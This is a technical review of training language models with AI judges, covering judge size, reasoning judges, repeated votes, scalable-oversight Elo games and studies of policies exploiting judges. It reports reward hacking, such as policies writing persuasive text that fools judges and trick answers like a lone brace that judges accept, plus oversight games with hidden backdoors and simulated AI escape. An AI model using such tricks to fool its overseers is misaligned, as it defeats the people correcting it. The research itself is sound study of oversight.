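In their creative-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues took the policies (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and the judges (0.6 to 14 billion) from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Each judge read two stories and named the better one. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the answer-only judges to output the letter of the story the gold model preferred. They trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewarded a judge when the verdict at the end of its reasoning matched the gold model's.

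The policies learned by online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for every prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the software discards the pair. Otherwise, training widens a margin m by minimising the loss −log σ(c·m), where c is a constant. The margin is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred story than that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting policy.

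The researchers compared the resulting policies by having the gold model choose between pairs of the policies' stories, then converted the outcomes into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows the average rating of the five highest-rated checkpoints in each run.

| Policy | Judge | Rating with answer-only judge | Rating with reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
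| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

The 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the answer-only judge grew past the policy's size. Among the reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

Raychev and colleagues fitted all 16 runs with a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount with each doubling in size. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy added 176 points and doubling the judge added 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116. These gains correspond to expected win rates of 66% to 73% against the smaller version.

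The fit accounts for 95% of the variance, but this is less impressive given that it uses six coefficients for 16 runs. It also hides a slowdown in the gains from larger judges. Going from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, which is 1.8 doublings, added 163 points, or about 90 per doubling. The fitted slope for judge size therefore depends heavily on the judges smaller than the policy. Every run had either a 4-billion-parameter policy or a 4-billion-parameter judge, so the data can't show whether a larger policy gains more from a larger judge. Answering that would require studies that vary both sizes together.

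Two of the settings have 12 billion parameters in total, divided in opposite ways. With answer-only judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, while the 4-billion-parameter policy with the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 1,513. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy with the larger judge scored higher, 1,488 to 1,402. However, by the operation counts used earlier, including the frozen copy, the larger policy with the answer-only judge takes about a third more compute per story.

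The 4-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge takes almost exactly as many operations per story as the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The two ratings are 15 points apart, which is practically a tie. The overseer uses 58% of the compute in the first setting and 17% in the second. In this experiment, at least, a developer could have divided the same training compute either way. The smaller policy would then take less compute to run after training.

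A narrow task can make a large judge unnecessary. *QUBRIC* found little difference between judges of 32 and 235 billion parameters when both applied a fixed list of criteria. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check factual claims by breaking them into questions, replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight specially trained models of 400 million parameters each. This cut the training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus a one-time 24 GPU-hours to train the small judges. Average accuracy on the training domain dropped from 86.3 to 85.8, and accuracy on two unfamiliar benchmarks dropped by about a point.

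### Reasoning judges in creative writing

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their peak rating was 126 points higher on average. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which reached 1,048 with a reasoning judge and 1,013 with an answer-only one. When the researchers resampled the comparisons behind the ratings, five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero. They ran each setting only once, so the resampling doesn't account for chance differences between training runs.

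Policies also kept more of their gains under answer-only judges, losing an average of 60 points from peak to final checkpoint, compared with 130 under reasoning judges. In one run, where the policy and its reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy clearly exploited the judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from separate tournaments, so only the changes are comparable.) The gold ratings imply that the later policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one.

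Against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, while the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. But against an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. If policy size alone caused the early peak, it should have appeared against both judges.

The gold model is a weak point in this comparison because it is also an answer-only judge, trained in the same way as the smaller ones. The researchers therefore used a different model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, to compare the policies' best checkpoints on 80 pairs of stories. The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons, 17 of the 40 where the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of the 40 where they had 14 billion.

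The paper calls this check inconclusive, and it doesn't show which judge is better. But the gold ratings of the same checkpoints imply about 60 wins out of 80, well above the range consistent with 42 wins. The advantage was probably smaller under the second evaluator than under the gold model, or there was none.

Another reason for caution is that, in the setting with 4 billion parameters on each side, 94% of the stories that the answer-only judge's policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold model still rated that checkpoint highly, but a person who read more than a few of the stories might not.

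### Reasoning judges on general instructions

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a wide mixture of user instructions instead of stories. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges on roughly 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and score (distillation), and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

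The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, as in the work on reward models, but even the largest didn't prevent it.

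With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers found that the Llama policy's score rose because the policy had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that persuaded the judge to give a high score. They saw this in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge also gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions already warned against answers written to win points. Adding more specific warnings didn't help.

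The same policy then did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark of open-ended questions, where a different model, GPT-4.1, judges answers in pairs. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's far more capable o3, and 39.1% on harder practical questions. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well.

This hardly counts as exploitation by the usual definition, since the proxy and gold scores rose together, but in practice it is worse than ordinary exploitation. A developer who monitors a gold judge during training can stop when its score starts to fall, but here it never fell. Some of the slow improvement early in the runs may have been real, but there is no way to tell how much without human ratings.

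The amount of reasoning mattered. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, each on reasoning of a different length. The last column gives the overseer's share of compute for an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 1,000-token answer, calculated from the earlier operation counts.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with gold judge | Overseer share |
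|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 21% |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 23% |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 33% |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.) Policies exploited the low-effort judge most severely. Gold scores were better with the medium-effort judge, especially for Qwen2.5, but on average still lower than with the high-effort judge.

A 14-billion-parameter judge that writes no reasoning has a share of 30% by the same count. A 4-billion-parameter judge that writes as much reasoning as the high-effort judge has a share of 20%, and the policies trained with it earned much higher gold scores. Reasoning was therefore the more efficient way to raise the gold score in this study, although the deceptive answers make it doubtful that the higher score was a real improvement.

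The judge used more of the hardware than these shares suggest. Training the policy took four machines with eight A100 chips each, and running the reasoning judge took another four. That the judge needed half of the hardware is consistent with generating text being slow for the number of operations it takes. A full run lasted about 120 hours, so running the judge took about 3,840 GPU-hours. Training a judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the times the paper gives for each stage, and a developer can reuse the judge in later runs.

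Comparing answers in pairs took far more compute than scoring them individually. With eight answers per prompt, scoring takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 28. Training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues ran only a small test. A Llama policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge again raised its gold score with the help of deceptive answers. It scored 86.2% on the harder practical questions, compared with 86.8% for o3.

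### Why the two studies disagree

The clearest difference between the two studies is what the reasoning judges learned from. Those in the instruction-following study imitated examples of the gold judge's reasoning, while those in the creative-writing study learned from verdicts alone because the gold model outputs only a letter. Liu and colleagues also trained judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters from verdicts alone, using reinforcement learning without distillation. Policies exploited these judges much as they had exploited the non-reasoning ones, so the two studies agree about reasoning judges that learn only from verdicts.

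The two studies still disagree about judges that don't reason. These judges held up fairly well in creative writing and badly on general instructions, perhaps because the studies used different types of gold judge. The gold judge wrote only a letter in the creative-writing study, and a chain of reasoning with a score in the other. In each study, the judge that had learned to reproduce all of the gold judge's output did better. Such a judge probably picks up more of the gold judge's faults, so a policy that exploits those faults would score well with both.

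Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this worry about their own result. The near-tie under their second evaluator and the deceptive answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b are both consistent with it. If the explanation is right, neither study shows which kind of judge leads to text that people prefer. A better experiment would have gold judges of both kinds, and preferably some people, rate the policies trained with each kind of judge.

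The task could also matter. Reasoning may help a judge more with instructions than with stories, because many instructions contain requirements that the judge can check one by one, while preferences between stories are largely a matter of taste. But reasoning did make judges more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

The training algorithms also differ. DPO uses only which of two answers ranks higher and keeps the policy close to its starting point, while the instruction-following runs used GRPO on numerical scores with no KL penalty. Neither difference looks decisive. Reasoning judges also did better in the small pairwise test, and KL penalties of several strengths failed to stop policies from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold rating with the weakest constraint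 toward the starting policy that they tried.

Length of training may be more important. The deceptive strategy became much more common after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the ratings in the creative-writing study stop near step 460. A step isn't the same amount of training in the two studies, but longer runs might have led to failures with the answer-only judges as well.

Reasoning seems to add little when the judge isn't trained for the task. The standard Qwen3-4B model, used as a reasoning judge without further training, soon gave its policies high scores, but their gold scores improved only slightly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before their verdict, after it, or not at all when checking medical and scientific answers against written criteria. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy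 in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the advantage was clearest with a small, 3-billion-parameter judge.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can mislead itself with an inaccurate critique. The result also suggests that a developer could save compute by prompting the judge for a verdict followed by a critique, then stopping it after the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes later can't influence the verdict.

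### Accuracy on a fixed test

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, because a training run for each candidate would take too much compute. The evidence against relying on that test is stronger than the evidence for or against having judges reason. The table shows five judges from the instruction-following study.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
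|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that policies exploited, and two judges with practically identical agreement gave opposite results.

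Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't always predict how well a judge will train a policy, even between versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 was right on 79.2% of the fixed pairs and the one from step 300 on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that judges with similar accuracy on a fixed test performed differently once training began on a coding task. It also found that more capable judges held up better, and that reasoning helped one judge (Qwen3 235B) but hurt another (GLM 5.1).

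The most obvious cause, as noted earlier, is that the policy's outputs change during training while the test stays the same. Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do. In DPO, a wrong verdict swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which changes the loss from −log σ(c·m) to −log σ(−c·m). Because σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to 1, the gradient changes by exactly c times the gradient of m, which is large for some pairs and small for others. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in quite different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they didn't have the data to measure it.

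Even an accurate judge can also provide little training signal for GRPO if it gives too many responses the same reward. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion as true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. When the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as the gold judge above, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. The policies trained on ratings still did better in seven of eight comparisons, because ratings produced fewer ties and so more groups contributed to the policy's training.

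Reasoning can make this problem worse. A common numerical reward is the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. After a page of reasoning that argues for one answer, the probability of naming that answer is often close to 1, whether the answer is slightly or vastly better. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead had the judge compare the answers in a group with each other, or with a few reference answers, and rewarded each answer according to how many comparisons it won. The policy's score on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of chat answers, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

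### What repeated votes buy

A reasoning judge may reach different verdicts on the same answer, depending on the reasoning it writes. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, found that running the same judge twice on the same input changed 6 to 9% of verdicts. A developer can reduce this randomness by running the judge several times and taking the average or majority verdict.

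*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) treats each score as a random draw from the judge's distribution of possible scores. The mean of k independent draws has the same expected value as a single draw but 1/k of the variance, so the first few extra draws remove most of the variance. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level maths, the mean of eight scores differed from the mean of 64 by no more than 5% of the scale's range on average.

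An answer-only judge doesn't need repeated votes, because a single pass gives the probability of every possible score and a developer can calculate the expected score from those probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did. Repeated voting therefore adds compute mainly for judges that already use a lot of it to reason.

Majority voting reinforces whatever the judge tends to conclude, so it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time about one answer and 30% of the time about another. A majority of five votes is right 84% of the time about the first and 16% about the second. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, using human-labelled research reports and coding sessions, and suggested starting with three to five votes.

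Combining votes from different models has limited benefit because good judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the three best judges beat the best one by about a point, at several times the cost. At least one judge in the whole pool was right in 99% of cases, but voting can't identify which one.

The most detailed measurements come from DeepSeek's researchers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to write its own principles for each question, criticise the answers and score them from 1 to 10. Adding up the scores from several samples improved its average result on a set of fixed tests:

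| Samples | Simple voting | Voting with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The filter is a second model that discards critiques it classifies as unreliable. Increasing the number of samples from one to eight gained 2.7 points, and increasing it from eight to 32 gained another 0.4.

Even the first gain is partly due to a low baseline, because voting requires some randomness in the judge's writing, which lowers the score of a single sample. The same judge scored 69.9 when it always chose the most likely next token. Compared with that score, eight votes gained 0.7 points and 32 gained 1.1. The filter gained more, probably because it removes some bad reasoning instead of averaging over it.

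The researchers also report that on one of the tests, 32 simple votes matched a 671-billion-parameter version of the judge. If every verdict has the same length, 32 verdicts from a 27-billion-parameter model take more operations than one from the larger model, since 32 × 27 is 864. The difference is even bigger because the larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Voting does let a developer with less memory get a similar result, and the votes can run in parallel.

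None of these tests involved training a policy. *RRC* did use repeated votes in training to settle each comparison between two answers, and its policies improved with more votes, with diminishing returns. Raychev and colleagues tried 5 and 16 votes on their fixed story pairs and found modest gains in accuracy, but decided to train with a single verdict for each order of the two stories.

In the terms Gao and colleagues used for reward models, votes reduce the random noise that slows the rise of the gold score but leave the consistent errors that eventually make it fall. A policy that reliably fools the judge will win most of the votes too, so extra votes seem more likely to speed up early progress than to delay exploitation.

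Repeated verdicts can also use as much compute as a much larger judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads a 1,000-token answer once and writes five separate 3,000-token verdicts uses the same number of operations as a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes one. That larger judge uses the most compute of any overseer in the earlier table. The studies described here didn't compare the two at equal compute, but only the larger judge might avoid errors that the smaller one makes every time.

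## Whether the capability gap or the judge itself drives exploitation

Policies usually take longer to exploit larger judges, and there are two possible explanations. One is that exploitation depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they describe the problem as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The other is that exploitation depends on the judge's own errors, regardless of the policy's size.

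The two accounts imply different budgets. In the earlier example, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge takes half of the training compute when the policy is the same size. If the developer moves to an 80-billion-parameter policy and the capability gap matters, the judge has to grow too, and growing it tenfold keeps its share at 50%. If only the judge's errors matter, the developer can keep the old judge, and its share falls to 9%.

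Most experiments can't separate the two accounts, because enlarging a judge while leaving the policy alone both reduces the judge's errors and increases its capability relative to the policy. Kenton and colleagues saw faster exploitation after weakening their judge, but that result is ambiguous for the same reason. To separate the accounts, researchers need to change the policy under a fixed judge, or compare policy-judge pairs with similar gaps but different judges. Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment when they compared two policy sizes, and the results favoured the judge account.

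### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out a model in which the capability gap can be measured and its effect calculated. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, a model instructed to get past the overseer, and they rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, the overseer wins with probability

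1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An adversary 400 points ahead leaves the overseer with 9%.

In each game, the researchers had every model play every other model as both overseer and adversary, then fitted two ratings per model to the results, one for each role. For general ability they used a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

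They then assumed that a game rating depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game and its rating stays at a floor. Above that level, the rating rises linearly with ability until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which further ability doesn't raise the rating. For example, a toddler learning chess would be at the floor, and a perfect tic-tac-toe player would be at the ceiling.

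To test this shape, Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a counting game. Players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then landing on 6, 11 and 16. The ratings showed all three stages, and the best models' ratings levelled off once their programs used this strategy.

The four oversight games produced messier results, and most showed only part of the curve. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability.

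| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of general ability on ratings | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improved, adversaries didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one killer hidden among the villagers | Both improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Both improved, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
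| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improved, adversaries hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% represents almost no oversight, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, though it is far higher than the figures for the other games. In those games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so their figures are harder to attribute to chance and can't be compared with debate's.

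All four figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, a span of 274 points. The researchers extended the fitted lines past that range and assumed that ratings would not level off. A 400-point gap is very wide compared with the 55 points between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. An online summary by the researchers, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls to nearly zero at gaps of around 1,000 points, although in the paper debate levels off near 50%.

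This model is often cited for the gap account, but its equations allow either account. Suppose both players are on the rising part of their curves, where each point of general ability adds s points to the overseer's game rating and t points to the adversary's. If g is the overseer's general ability and h is the adversary's, the adversary's lead in the game is

th − sg + c = t(h − g) + (t − s)g + c,

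where c is a constant that depends on how hard the game is for each side. If s and t are equal, the second term disappears and only the gap, h − g, matters. If t is zero, the lead is c − sg, which depends on the overseer's ability and not on the adversary's. The ratings for debate and Wargames were close to this second case. In those games a developer would want an overseer above some fixed standard and could ignore how capable the adversary was, at least over the range of models tested.

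A stronger adversary helped most in the game Backdoor Code. To win, an adversary had to write a backdoor that passed the program's ordinary tests, gave a wrong output on a chosen input and escaped the overseer's notice. More capable models had the advantage because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they were better at deception. The overseer was no less likely to notice a working backdoor written by a strong model than one written by a weak model.

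The games involved no training. Each adversary had a prompt instructing it to misbehave and a limited number of attempts. A policy under reinforcement learning makes hundreds of thousands of attempts against the same judge, and training reinforces the ones that score well, which puts a different kind of pressure on the judge. Engels and colleagues list training from human feedback among the settings where they would like to see the model applied next.

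### Checking a strong model in several steps

Nested oversight lets a developer avoid having the weakest overseer check the strongest model directly. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. Each step is easier because the capability gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

As an example, take a target that is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, with both ratings rising one point for each point of ability. The game therefore favours the overseer by 200 points when the two players are equally capable. Splitting the climb into n equal steps gives the adversary a lead of 500/n − 200 in each game. The chance that all n steps succeed is

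(1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))^(−n).

| Steps | Ability gap in each step | Adversary's lead in each game | Success in each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best, though even that plan fails about four times in five. A third step would make each contest easier, but the risk of failing one more contest outweighs that benefit.

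The second step needs an intermediate model, which requires no extra compute if the developer already has one from an earlier generation. Otherwise, improving the first overseer may be simpler. By the same formula, making it 41 points stronger would raise the chance of success in a single step to the same 18.4%.

The best number of steps depends on which side the game favours. Engels and colleagues found that a single step is best if the adversary has the advantage at equal ability, because the overseer will probably lose each extra contest. If the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches the ability gap multiplied by log(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points. In their fitted games, the best number of steps grew with the gap for Mafia, debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code, it rose to two and then fell back to one, because adversaries improved faster than overseers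 and eventually gained the advantage.

The success rates in the table of games already assume the best number of nested steps, so changing that number would not raise them. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the contests are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors.

### Crossing policies with judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two accounts in actual training. The policies were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to solve grade-school maths problems. The judges came from several families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated version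 of the judge's confidence in "yes". Wang ran twelve combinations of policy and judge two to four times each, for a total of 42 runs.

Before training, Wang set a threshold for each combination so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The depth of exploitation is the increase in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers during training, divided by the share of wrong answers it rejected at the start. For example, if a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% after it, the depth is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.5.

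Wang measured how well a judge discriminates by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The judge's advantage over the policy is the log odds of its AUC minus the log odds that the policy solves a problem. If the capability gap drives exploitation, a judge with a larger advantage should resist exploitation for longer.

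Wang chose two comparisons in advance in which the judge with the larger advantage was also the weaker one. The table also gives the average number of training steps before depth reached 0.5 and the average depth over steps 101 to 150.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's advantage | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
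| A | 1.5B | 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy exploited the judge with the larger advantage sooner and more deeply. In A, the difference in timing is 3.5-fold at the threshold in the table, but that threshold lies just above the level where the 7-billion-parameter judge's curve flattened, which may exaggerate the delay. At a depth of 0.3 the difference is 2.6-fold, and it is about as large when Wang measures progress by KL divergence instead of steps.

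Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and exploitation depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between depth and the judge's advantage was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Within each family the larger judge did better, as in the earlier judge comparisons, but size predicted performance poorly across families. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 0.85 for OLMo 2 with 7 billion, although these judges use almost the same compute to read an answer. Choosing between them made about as much difference as moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5 family, which lowered depth from 0.98 to 0.37.

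The exploits in these runs were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, the policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than about 4 percentage points on average in any combination, and under the weakest judges it collapsed, in one case from 33% to 2%. So there was no clear early phase in which the proxy and gold scores rose together, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by about 5 points and the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the smaller policy's lack of progress may not have been caused by the judge.

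These results count against the gap account, but they can't rule it out. With only two policies, a judge's advantage is the log odds of its AUC minus one of two constants, so advantage and AUC mostly move together. Wang found that 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to show that either measure predicts the depth or timing of exploitation better than the other. Many of the combinations also share a judge or a policy, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty. The definition of advantage is also awkward, because it compares a judge's skill at marking answers with a policy's skill at producing them.

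The gap account mainly concerns judges weaker than the policy, but nearly all the judges tested were at least as large as the policy. The one exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen3 family, paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy exploited it almost completely, to a depth of 0.98, but it had already reached 0.97 against a judge of its own size, so a smaller judge could hardly have done worse. The small judge also solved nearly as many problems as the policy, 58.5% against 61%, so it wasn't clearly weaker. It came from another model family and used a different prompt format, so any difference in exploitation couldn't be attributed to size alone. The policy took slightly longer to exploit the small judge than the one of its own size, which is weak evidence against a gap effect.

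This judge also complicates the view that the judge itself drives exploitation. Its AUC with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was 0.702, almost the same as the 0.697 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, yet the policy exploited it sooner and more deeply than the Llama judge. A judge's average ability to discriminate therefore doesn't capture everything that matters in training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that exploitation of one weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, grew at a similar rate with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judge marked answers to medical questions. With the smallest policy, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end.

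Changing the judge had a much larger effect than enlarging the policy. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the panel rejected only 15 to 21% of the new credits, and that share didn't rise during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and gpt-oss-120b 4.8%. Over the medical and science runs together, GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many exploited credits as gpt-oss-120b, although its initial rate of wrong credits was only two to four times as high. The study varied the policy's size but didn't measure its capability relative to the judge, so it can't show what happens when the policy is far more capable than the judge.

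### How an error becomes exploitation

A policy learns to exploit an error only if the judge is prone to it, the policy produces an output that triggers it, and training makes such outputs more common. Neither account of exploitation covers all three conditions, because the capability gap account compares general abilities and the other is only about the judge.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used the first two conditions to predict exploitation before training began. Their judges compared a policy's answers to maths problems with the reference answers. Some judges accepted answers that consisted only of an opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers listed 14 such patterns and calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

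Exposure multiplied by 256, the number of answers in each training step, gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time would produce about six, while one that appears in 0.3% of answers would produce fewer than one, even if it fooled the judge 90% of the time.

On its own, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and in control runs it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples of all 14 patterns, setting how common each was independently of how easily it fooled the judge, so that they could test the two factors separately.

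In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers included just two patterns, chosen so that one of these two factors alone would predict the wrong pattern. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six. It also did so in three of four runs in which a simple rule blocked one of the patterns.

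Exposure also predicted when exploitation took hold. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps this took. In the main runs, a pattern had received between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards by the time it took hold, which suggests that a policy needs a few hundred such rewards to learn a trick. In those runs, no pattern took hold if it received fewer than about two undeserved rewards per step at the start.

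Overall accuracy was a misleading predictor of whether policies would exploit a judge. The developers of one judge fine-tuned a version of it for checking answers, which raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. But the fine-tuned version accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one.

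Size did not protect judges from these tricks either. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter judge built to compare answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model with 35 billion parameters, accepted the brace on 85% of them. On this evidence, a developer whose judge has a known fault should fix it before putting compute into a larger judge.

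The direction of a judge's mistakes matters too, because a policy can gain reward from wrong answers that the judge accepts but not from right answers that it rejects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies against deliberately degraded checkers while an exact checker recorded the true reward. Training against one over-accepting checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repetition, and policies exploited a second over-accepting checker even more. Some ordinary language models also accept far too much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested candidate judges and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%.

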